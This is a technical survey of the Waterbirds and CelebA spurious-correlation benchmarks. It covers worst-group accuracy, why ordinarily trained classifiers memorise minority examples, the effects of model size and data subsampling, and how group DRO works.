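# Subpopulation shift and spurious-correlation benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA and their successors

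## What do Waterbirds and CelebA test?

Waterbirds and CelebA are labelled image datasets that researchers use to test whether a classifier still works on kinds of picture that were rare in its training data. In Waterbirds, the classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water, and most landbirds appear in front of a forest. A classifier trained in the ordinary way gets nearly all of these typical pictures right, but it often labels a gull in front of bamboo as a landbird. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, poses a similar problem. The classifier has to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people in the training set are men.

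Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds and set up the CelebA task in the form that most later work uses. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each dataset using empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of minimising the average loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) over all training examples. On Waterbirds, the network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the kind of image it handled worst. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The lower figure in each pair is the worst-group accuracy, the usual score on these benchmarks.

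### Attributes, groups and mixtures

Every example consists of an input $x$ (the image), a class $y$ (what the classifier must predict) and an attribute $a$ (another property of the input). The attribute is the background in Waterbirds and the person's gender in CelebA. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) defines a group as a combination of a class and an attribute value. With two classes and two backgrounds, Waterbirds has four groups: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. A minority group has few training examples, usually because it breaks the common link between attribute and class. The smallest in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land, with 56 training images.

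The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but may not hold where someone later uses the classifier. The bird itself is the core feature, since it defines the class whatever the background. Group labels record which group each example belongs to. Researchers may use them in training or scoring, but the classifier receives only the image at test time.

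Now let $P_g$ stand for the distribution of examples within group $g$, for instance all the pictures of waterbirds on land that one might draw. The training and test data are both mixtures of these group distributions, with different weights:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g.$$

The weights in each mixture are non-negative and add up to one. Subpopulation shift means that $\beta$ differs from $\alpha$ while every $P_g$ stays the same. For example, waterbirds on land may become more common while looking the same as before.

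*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, distinguishes subpopulation shift from domain generalisation. In domain generalisation, the test data come from new sources, such as a hospital that contributed no tissue slides to the training set. Under subpopulation shift, the training set includes every group in the test set, though perhaps only a few examples of some groups.

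Nobody knows the test weights $\beta$ in advance. One response is to ask how badly a classifier could do under any weights at all, and this turns out to have a simple answer. Write $L_g$ for the classifier's expected loss on group $g$. Its expected loss on a mixture is then $\sum_g \beta_g L_g$, a weighted average of four numbers. A weighted average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, and it equals the largest number when all the weight sits there. So

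$$\sup_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g L_g = \max_g L_g.$$

Sagawa and colleagues use a linear programming argument. The expected loss is linear in the group weights, so it is highest at a corner of the set of possible weightings, where all the weight is on one group. Likewise, expected accuracy is lowest when all the weight is on one group. If a classifier gets 60% on its worst group and more on the others, no mixture of the four groups can bring its expected accuracy below 60%. This is the reason for reporting worst-group accuracy as a summary of robustness.

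The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the choice of groups. Earlier work on robust optimisation often guarded against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. That covers many kinds of shift, but as Sagawa and colleagues point out, it also covers implausible ones, and the resulting models can be too pessimistic. Defining groups uses prior knowledge about what is likely to change, but somebody has to think of the relevant attribute beforehand. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds does not measure how well a model classifies birds photographed at night, and it no longer guarantees a minimum accuracy if the waterbirds on land in a new collection belong to species missing from the benchmark.

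### How the images and groups came about

Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of bird photographs with a species label and a pixel-level outline for each bird. Sagawa and colleagues labelled two groups of species as waterbirds: seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and a group they call waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). They labelled every other species as a landbird. They then cut each bird out along its outline and placed it on a scene from Places, a large collection of photographs of locations. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

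In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. The dataset keeps CUB's official split between training and test photographs, with a random 20% of the training photographs set aside for validation (choosing hyperparameters and deciding when to stop training).

In the validation and test sets, by contrast, half of each class appears on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues did this to get usable estimates for the rare groups. With a 95/5 split, about 64 of the 1,284 waterbirds in the test set would have been on land, and about 13 in the validation set. They acknowledge that in an ordinary project the validation data would be a random slice of the training data and just as skewed, and they expected tuning on such data to be harder and noisier. The balanced validation set therefore gives every method on Waterbirds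 some help that a practitioner may not have.

Unlike Waterbirds, whose images are composites, CelebA is an existing dataset of about 200,000 face images annotated for many traits. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the class and the annotation "male" as the attribute, and kept the official training, validation and test sets unchanged. They could not composite more images of blond men, the smallest group, so that group is small in all three sets.

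Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, list the full group counts.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Waterbirds** | | | |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| **CelebA** | | | |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
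| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Idrissi and colleagues report the Waterbirds training counts with both the class names and the backgrounds swapped, so waterbirds on water appear to be the largest group and landbirds on water the smallest. The original description by Sagawa and colleagues gives the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, which agrees with the table above.

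The Waterbirds test set balances backgrounds within each class but not the classes themselves, with about 3.5 landbirds for every waterbird. The CelebA test set hardly differs from the training set, as blond men make up 0.85% of the training images and 0.90% of the test images. CelebA as distributed therefore contains almost no shift. Researchers introduce the shift by scoring each group separately and reporting the lowest result, which amounts to imagining a test set made up entirely of that group. Because the test set has only 180 blond men, classifying one more of them correctly raises the group's score by over half a percentage point.

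The two datasets also differ in how accurate a classifier can be using the attribute alone. On Waterbirds, a classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds is right on 95% of the training images and exactly half of the test images. It is wrong on every image in both minority groups.

No equally good rule exists for CelebA. In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, according to figures in Idrissi and colleagues. Someone who knew only the person's gender would do best to guess "not blond" for everybody, which is right on 85.1% of the training images. Gender helps a CelebA classifier only when combined with evidence about hair. For example, a classifier that is unsure about the hair can choose "not blond" when the face is a man's.

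### Two ways of computing average accuracy

Papers usually report average accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy, but they calculate the average in two ways. Because the Waterbirds test set has different group proportions from the training set, Sagawa and colleagues measure accuracy on each of the four groups and weight the results by the groups' shares of the training data. Rudner and colleagues do the same. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, defines average accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier gets right.

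An invented classifier shows how much this matters on Waterbirds.

| Group | Accuracy | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 99% | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Landbird on water | 75% | 3.8% | 38.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 60% | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 95% | 22.0% | 11.1% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 96.7% when groups are weighted by their share of the training set and 84.9% on the raw test set. Its worst-group accuracy is 60% under either convention. A reader who found the two averages in separate papers might conclude that one method beats another by 12 points, even though both figures describe the same classifier.

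Most of that difference comes from landbirds on water rather than from the worst group, waterbirds on land. Landbirds on water make up under 4% of the training set but almost 39% of the test set, so the same error rate on them lowers the average by about one point under the training weights and by nearly ten on the raw test set. Waterbirds on land are so scarce in training that a classifier that got them all wrong would lose only 1.2 points of reweighted average, which is why the average can be 97.3% when worst-group accuracy is 60.0%.

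The reweighted average estimates accuracy on data with the same group proportions as the training set, and it shows how much accuracy a method loses on common cases to do better on rare ones. The raw average estimates accuracy when birds appear equally often on either background. Yang and colleagues also report "adjusted accuracy", which weights all groups equally and would be 82.25% for the invented classifier. For CelebA, the reweighted and raw averages differ little because the training and test proportions are so close.

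### Four kinds of shift

A change in group weights can come about in several ways, and a low worst-group accuracy does not reveal which of them caused the trouble. Yang and colleagues separate them by treating an image as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a class given the image into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

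The first factor measures how strongly the core features indicate the class. For a gull, these features are the bill, wings and plumage. Yang and colleagues assume that this factor is the same in training and test data, since gulls look the same in both.

The second factor is the attribute's frequency within this class divided by its frequency across all classes, given the same core features. If the background were unrelated to the kind of bird, the factor would equal one and have no effect. In the Waterbirds training data, it is far below one for a waterbird on land and somewhat above one for a landbird on land.

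The third factor, $P(y)$, is the frequency of the class. It favours landbirds in every picture, whatever the background.

Suppose that backgrounds are assigned to birds at random within each class. In the training set, the formula's attribute factor for a land background is then about 19, because 95% of landbirds but only 5% of waterbirds appear on land. The class factor is 3.3, because there are 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Multiplied together, these factors favour "landbird" by about 62 to 1, which is the ratio of the 3,498 landbirds on land to the 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that has learned the training probabilities accurately will therefore output "waterbird" for a bird on land only if the bird's appearance favours that class by more than 62 to 1. In the test set, land backgrounds are equally common in both classes, so the odds against "waterbird" from background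 and class together fall to 3.5 to 1.

The same calculation for a blond man in CelebA gives odds of 48 to 1 in favour of "not blond", but these odds break down differently, into a factor of about 8.4 from gender and about 5.7 from the general scarcity of blond hair. Even for women, among whom blond hair is more common, the odds are roughly 3 to 1 against "blond". Correcting only for the rarity of the blond class, without using gender, would therefore remove a good part of the difficulty.

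Yang and colleagues use the decomposition to define four basic shifts, which can occur together in one dataset.

- **Spurious correlation.** An attribute value goes with a particular class in training but not in the test. The second factor becomes large for that class, and the classifier grows too confident whenever the attribute is present.
- **Attribute imbalance.** Some attribute values are much rarer than others in training and equally common in the test. This also works through the second factor, and it lowers confidence on examples with the rare value. The definition assumes that the classes themselves are balanced, to keep the two effects apart.
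- **Class imbalance.** Some classes are much rarer than others in training and equally common in the test. The third factor then pulls predictions towards the common classes.
- **Missing attribute values.** Some attribute values never occur in training and do occur in the test. The authors call this attribute generalisation. No reweighting of the training data can help directly, because there is nothing to reweight; the classifier has to have learned core features that hold up in the new setting.

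Attribute values that are absent from training fit the idea of subpopulation shift only loosely. They can be written in the mixture notation by setting a training weight $\alpha_g$ to zero, but Koh and colleagues require every test group to appear in training and would treat a new group as domain generalisation.

To compare datasets, Yang and colleagues measured how strong each shift was in the training data. One of their measures was Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association between attribute and class) to 1 (perfect association).

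| Shift and measure | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spurious correlation: Cramér's V | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Attribute imbalance: share of the commoner value minus share of the rarer | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Class imbalance: share of the commoner class minus share of the rarer | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Missing attribute values | none | none |

They classify Waterbirds as having the first three shifts and CelebA as having spurious correlation and class imbalance. The definitions fit the test sets only loosely, because neither has equal numbers in each class. Rudner and colleagues count 13.3% blond examples in CelebA's test set and 14.9% in its training set, although they describe blond examples as more common in the test set.

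Waterbirds and CelebA overlap less than their frequent pairing suggests. Waterbirds mainly tests whether a classifier has learned to ignore a background that predicts the class almost perfectly, using composite images. CelebA combines a much weaker correlation with a rarer class, and a method can raise its worst-group accuracy there by dealing with either. Yang and colleagues caution that their measures capture how closely the attribute tracks the class, but not how easily a network can detect the attribute in the image. A correlation does harm only if the network can detect the attribute, although they expect that it usually can when the attribute is as visible as an image background.

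## Why does ordinary training fail on small groups?

A classifier may do badly on a rare group because it never learned to label that group's training images, or because what it learned from them does not carry over to new images. To find out which, Sagawa and colleagues compared accuracy on training and test images. They trained their ResNet-50 with ERM to convergence, until the loss had almost stopped falling, using the network's standard settings. They also trained it with a much stronger weight penalty, a term in the loss that keeps the weights small and makes it harder to fit every example.

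| Dataset and weight penalty | Training, average | Training, worst group | Test, average | Test, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, strong | 97.6% | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| CelebA, standard | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong | 95.7% | 40.4% | 95.8% | 37.8% |

With standard settings, the network labelled almost every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Training accuracy hardly differed between groups, so the failure on small groups must lie in generalisation to new images of the same kind. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from training to test by 2.7 points on average, but by 40 points in the worst group. Methods that only put more weight on the minority's training loss, such as group DRO, have almost nothing left to reduce once the network fits every training image.

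With the strong penalty, the network failed differently. It could no longer fit every training image, and it fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, which contribute little to the average loss. On Waterbirds it classified only about a third of the worst group's training images correctly. Poor generalisation therefore explains the failure of networks trained until they fit every image, which is common practice with image models, but ERM can also fail to fit a minority group's training images.

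*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports that ordinarily trained models often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did poorly on them at test time. In one case, worst-group test accuracy was almost zero.

### How a model memorises the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, used a toy model to study how a classifier can fit minority examples without learning what they have in common. Idrissi and colleagues adapted it into a version that is easy to plot. The class $y$ and the attribute $a$ each equal $-1$ or $+1$, and every input has three parts:

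$$x = (4s,\; c,\; 20\,\mathbf{n}).$$

The core feature $c$ is a single number scattered around $y$ and represents the bird. The spurious feature $s$ is a single number scattered around $a$ and represents the background. The noise $\mathbf{n}$ consists of 1,200 numbers scattered around zero, unrelated to the class or the attribute, like the exact arrangement of leaves in one photograph.

Each of these numbers has a standard deviation of 0.15 around its centre. Idrissi and colleagues then multiply the spurious feature by 4 and the noise by 20, and leave the core feature unchanged. In training, the spurious attribute has a correlation of 0.8 with the class, so the two agree in 90% of examples if both values are equally common. The core attribute always agrees with the class, and the core feature falls on the wrong side of zero only about once in a hundred billion draws. A classifier could therefore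 get everything right using the core feature alone.

Logistic regression, which adds up the features with a weight on each to get a score, nevertheless fails on the minority. Training by gradient descent goes roughly like this:

1. **The spurious feature takes the lead.** Starting from zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of $y$ times the feature. That average is $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$ for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature. Since the spurious values are also four times as large, their part of the score grows about 13 times as fast.
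2. **The majority's loss shrinks.** The spurious feature gives the right answer for these examples. Most of the remaining loss comes from the minority, where the feature points to the wrong class.
3. **The noise repairs the minority one example at a time.** Random patterns in 1,200 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Moving the weights along one example's pattern therefore corrects the score of that example and hardly affects the others. This is what "memorising" means here.
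4. **The loss approaches zero.** Little pressure remains to increase the weight on the core feature. A new minority example comes with new noise, which the memorised weights do not match, so the spurious feature determines the prediction and gets it wrong.

Idrissi and colleagues plot the predictions of three classifiers against the spurious and core features. With ordinary training (ERM), the predicted class depends mainly on the spurious feature, except in small regions around the minority training examples, where noise overrides it. For the second classifier, they discard majority examples until all groups are the same size. The spurious feature then no longer predicts the class, so the classifier relies on the core feature. The third uses reweighting, which keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often. It also does well on the worst group, but only with careful early stopping,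 because worst-group accuracy declines as training continues.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the noise is essential by training a classifier with and without it. In its setup, the spurious feature agrees with the class in 90% of training examples and has a scale of 5. Without noise, the classifier first relied on the spurious feature, but it could fit the minority examples only by shifting to the core feature, and it ended up classifying new minority examples correctly. With noise, it memorised the minority examples and failed on new ones. In this setting, the spurious correlation did lasting harm only when the classifier could memorise the minority examples.

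The speed of learning does not fully explain why training settles on memorising when the core feature would fit every example. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces this to the solutions that gradient descent favours. If a linear classifier can fit all its training data, long training with the logistic loss leads towards the max-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the closest training example. Equivalently, this classifier has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 towards its correct label. If the spurious feature has values ten times as large as the core feature, it needs a weight of only 0.1 to do what the core feature does with a weight of 1. The classifier can then use noise in the inputs to fit the examples where the spurious feature points to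 the wrong label.

Puli and colleagues trained such a classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. It correctly labelled about 90% of new examples where the spurious feature agreed with the class, and about 30% where it did not. They also proved that, in the same kind of setting, a classifier that gives every training example the same margin uses only the core feature. This suggests that the preference for a large margin causes the failure, since the data contain enough information for a better solution.

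Average accuracy on data like the training set may not reveal that a model fails on small groups. For linear regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss on such data, so some reliance can reduce that loss.

### When larger models do worse

A model with less capacity to memorise might be forced to learn the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in a 2020 paper by varying model size. For CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 networks with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they took image features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, combined them at random to make from 1 to 10,000 new features, and fitted logistic regression to the result. They divided the loss on each example by its group's share of the training set, so that every group counted equally.

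Larger models had higher average accuracy on both datasets but lower worst-group accuracy. The narrowest CelebA network reached 74.4% on its worst test group, although it mislabelled 12.4% of the training images in its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features reached 73.4%, while models that fitted all the training data reached 57.6% at best. Overparameterised models, which are larger than they need to be to fit the training data, did worst on the smallest groups, blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

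Larger models had lower worst-group accuracy when trained with the reweighted loss. Under plain ERM, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size, below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds. Small models did well on the worst group only when the loss gave the minority enough weight.

Sagawa and colleagues then used simulated data to find out when size does harm. They generated 3,000 examples with 100 core features and 100 spurious features, and made the core features much noisier, with a variance of 100 against 1. The attribute agreed with the class in 90% of examples. Larger models again did worse on the minority, but this depended on two conditions:

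- **The majority must be large enough.** With equal groups, the larger models did better than all the smaller ones.
- **The spurious features must be informative enough compared with the core features.** Small models came out ahead only when the spurious features were at least as informative.

They argue that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. In the simulation's default settings, the average of the 100 core features has a standard deviation of 1 around the class value, so it has the wrong sign in about 16% of cases. A classifier that relied on the core features would therefore have to memorise about 480 of the 3,000 examples. One that relied on the spurious features, which identify the attribute almost perfectly, would have to memorise only the 300 minority examples. If the groups were equal in size, relying on the spurious features would require memorising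 1,500 examples, far more than relying on the core features.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for max-margin classifiers. The proof assumes, among other conditions, at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, a noisy core feature and a spurious feature with very little noise. Under these conditions, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. A model without noise features, trained with reweighting under similar conditions, misclassifies less than a quarter. Waterbirds has only about 19 majority examples for each minority example, so the theorem shows that the mechanism can occur but does not explain the benchmark's results.

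It is also doubtful that the core feature is noisy in these images, since a bird's body or a person's hair usually settles the label. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the core feature might instead be accurate but more complicated to learn. Ordinary training also fails in the toy models with a clean core feature, so the failure does not depend on noise in that feature. It does not require an overparameterised model either, since it also occurs in the classifier with 300 features and 1,000 examples.

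Later work has narrowed the claim about size further. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that increasing model size under plain ERM did not hurt worst-group performance, and often improved it when the models were pretrained. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) proved that larger models can do better on the minority group in random-feature regression, but found that they sometimes do worse in ordinary linear regression. Their setup gives both groups the same inputs but different relationships between input and output, so it has no spurious feature like the background in Waterbirds.

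A model's learned features may serve small groups better than its predictions suggest. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) found in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* that refitting the final layer or shifting the decision threshold could correct much of the bias after ordinary training. With either correction, larger models could do better on the worst group.

### Why throwing away data can help

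If a large majority encourages models to memorise the minority, removing majority examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training images in CelebA and 4.6% in Waterbirds. Increasing model size now improved accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced data had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average accuracies were about the same, at 88.9% and 88.7%.

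This is odd, because reweighting also balances the groups and discards no data. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) proves that the two approaches lead to the same classifier when data are unlimited. They differ when the data are limited and the model can fit every training example. Multiplying an example's loss by 20 does not change which linear classifier has the largest margin, but removing examples can.

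Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) gave a geometric explanation in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*. In one dimension, the max-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. Suppose the majority class has 10,000 examples centered at $-3.5$ and the minority class has 100 centered at $+3.5$, both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary at zero would minimize the higher of the two classes' error rates.

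The highest of 10,000 Gaussian draws is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below it. The majority therefore extends up to about 0.35 and the minority down to about 1.0, so the boundary ends up near 0.67, on the minority's side of zero. This boundary misclassifies about 0.23% of new minority examples, ten times as many as a boundary at zero would. Cutting the majority to 100 examples makes both classes extend equally far on average, which moves the average boundary back to zero.

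The effect depends on the tails of the distribution, the regions far from its centre. Gaussian tails have no end, so a larger sample reaches further out. A uniform distribution has a hard edge, and large and small samples both nearly reach it, so discarding data brings no systematic gain. Chaudhuri and colleagues use the term "heavy tails", but their theorems compare Gaussian-type tails, which statisticians call light, with bounded distributions. They did not study truly heavy tails, where extreme values are much more common.

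With imbalanced groups, the boundary tilts instead of moving sideways. If each group's examples form a round cloud, and the majority cloud in a class is wide enough to enclose the minority cloud, the classifier learns the same boundary as it would without the minority, and so uses the spurious feature. The theorem requires the majority cloud to extend farther from its centre than the minority cloud does, by at least the distance between the two centres. For Gaussian groups of 3,498 and 56 examples, the largest and smallest in Waterbirds, the difference is only about 1.3 standard deviations. The theorem therefore best describes an attribute that shifts the features slightly, which may not be true of a change from forest to ocean.

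Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested whether discarding data helps when a classifier has few features. They reduced the 2,048 features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 to four combinations that held about 99% of the variation. Fitting the final layer to a balanced subset instead of all the data raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. A linear layer with four inputs can hardly memorise individual images, so these gains fit the geometric account. But the ResNet-50 had already trained on those images and may have memorised some of them. Chaudhuri and colleagues say only that the effect of tails might contribute to the gains from discarding data.

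The effect of discarding examples also depends on which ones are discarded. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes without using the attribute. On CelebA, discarding images of non-blond people increased the share of blond men and improved worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, discarding images of landbirds also cut the number of rare images of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell. When they instead gave the rarer class more weight, worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed during long training.

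Discarding data is harder to justify when a model cannot fit all its training examples. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) studied this case for a refitted final layer and found that well-chosen weights work better than discarding data. The usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes, is too small because it ignores how many features the layer has. When the minority class is 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, their formula gives a weight of 7 instead of 4. *Restoring balance* (2024) likewise finds that, when classes are imbalanced, cutting the majority all the way down to the minority's size works less well than repeating minority examples or combining the two methods.

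## How do methods that use group labels work?

A method that knows which group each image belongs to can change the training loss, change the mix of images that the network trains on, or leave the trained network alone and refit only its final layer. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the loss. It trains the network to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest one. Write $\hat{L}_g(\theta)$ for the average training loss on group $g$ of a network with parameters $\theta$. The goal is

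$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat{L}_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g \hat{L}_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The right-hand side, a worst-case mixture of the groups, suggests a training procedure, which is to move the weights towards the groups with high loss while the network reduces the weighted loss.

### One step of group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues alternate between the two. In its full-batch form, which uses all the training data at each step, their algorithm repeats three operations:

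1. **Raise each group's weight** according to its loss: $q'_g = q_g \exp(\eta_q \hat{L}_g(\theta))$, where $\eta_q$ sets how fast the weights react.
2. **Renormalise**, dividing each $q'_g$ by their sum so that the weights add up to one again.
3. **Take a weighted gradient step**: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \hat{L}_g(\theta)$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate.

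Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.05, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.1. The table uses $\eta_q = 0.1$, the value Idrissi and colleagues chose for their experiments. Its last column shows the weights after ten updates if the losses stayed the same.

| Group | Loss | Starting weight | Multiplier | After one update | After ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 0.05 | 0.250 | 1.005 | 0.235 | 0.110 |
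| Landbird on water | 0.90 | 0.250 | 1.094 | 0.255 | 0.257 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.60 | 0.250 | 1.174 | 0.274 | 0.518 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.10 | 0.250 | 1.010 | 0.236 | 0.115 |

The gradient step then uses the new weights, which give waterbirds on land 27.4% of the total, compared with 1.2% under ERM, where each group counts in proportion to its size. Each update changes the weights only a little, but the ratio between two groups' weights keeps growing as long as their losses differ. The procedure therefore settles only when the groups that still have weight have about the same loss. A group that stays easier than the others ends up with almost no weight.

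Computing every group's loss on all the data at each step would be slow, so the stochastic version draws a group at random and then one example from it. It raises only that group's weight and multiplies the example's gradient by the weight. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches and report that training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, but they found it unstable in some settings.

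They also proved a guarantee for convex losses, whose graphs never rise above the straight line segment between any two of their points. After $T$ steps, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$ in expectation, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental.

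### Why it needs regularisation

Once a network fits every training image, the multipliers are all near one and the gradients almost vanish. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with either a strong weight penalty or early stopping, and measured accuracy on the worst group.

| Group DRO with | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
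| Standard settings | 100.0% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 74.2% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

On CelebA with standard settings, group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1%. The strong penalty was 1,000 times the usual one on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. Early stopping ended training after one pass through the data, compared with the standard 50 passes on CelebA and 300 on Waterbirds.

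Regularisation alone does not help the rare groups. ERM with early stopping reached only 6.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 25.0% on the worst CelebA group. A regularised network trained with ERM concentrates its errors in the rare groups, while group DRO spreads them more evenly but somewhat lowers average accuracy. On CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8% for standard ERM, 93.5% for group DRO with the strong penalty and 91.8% for group DRO with early stopping.

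One Waterbirds result fits this account less well. With standard settings, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 60.0% for ERM, although both networks fitted every training image. Both objectives were close to their minimum by the end of training, so the difference presumably comes from the path training took to get there.

### Allowing for group size

Even with the strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore still leave unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that depends on the number of training examples $n_g$ in the group:

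$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

The constant $C$ is a hyperparameter, and the square root is there because many theoretical bounds on overfitting depend on sample size in the same way. On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ gave the best validation result. The term is then 0.267 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.034 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the loss on waterbirds on land has to be about 0.23 lower than the loss on landbirds on land for the two adjusted losses to be equal. The term does not depend on $\theta$, so it has no gradient. It affects training only through the group weights, and adding it to ERM would change nothing.

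The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$ it overcorrected, so the small groups did better but the large ones did worse. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, as expected, because even the smallest group has 1,387 images, for which $C = 2$ would add just 0.054.

In a wider search over penalties, stopping times and adjustments, the best group DRO models reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, while ERM reached 63.7% and 47.8%. Later papers usually quote these group DRO figures.

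Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO with slightly wrong groups. They replaced the "male" label in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant traits, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, about eight points less than with the correct attribute. ERM reached 37.8% under the same penalty.

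### Can fixed weights do the same job?

Group DRO changes the group weights during training, which makes it more complicated than training with one fixed weight per group. The changing weights are not necessary when the loss is convex. Sagawa and colleagues proved that in this case, under some technical conditions on the set of possible parameters, there is always a fixed mixture of the groups for which the group DRO solution also minimises the ordinary weighted loss. The proof uses the fact that, for convex losses, minimising over parameters and maximising over weights give the same value in either order. The result has limited practical use because finding the right weights requires solving the group DRO problem first.

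The equivalence between group DRO and a fixed weighting fails for non-convex losses. A counterexample uses only two data points and one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Group DRO gives a value $\theta^*$ at which the worse of the two losses is 0.6. Any fixed weighting instead gives $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, where one data point has a loss of 1.0.

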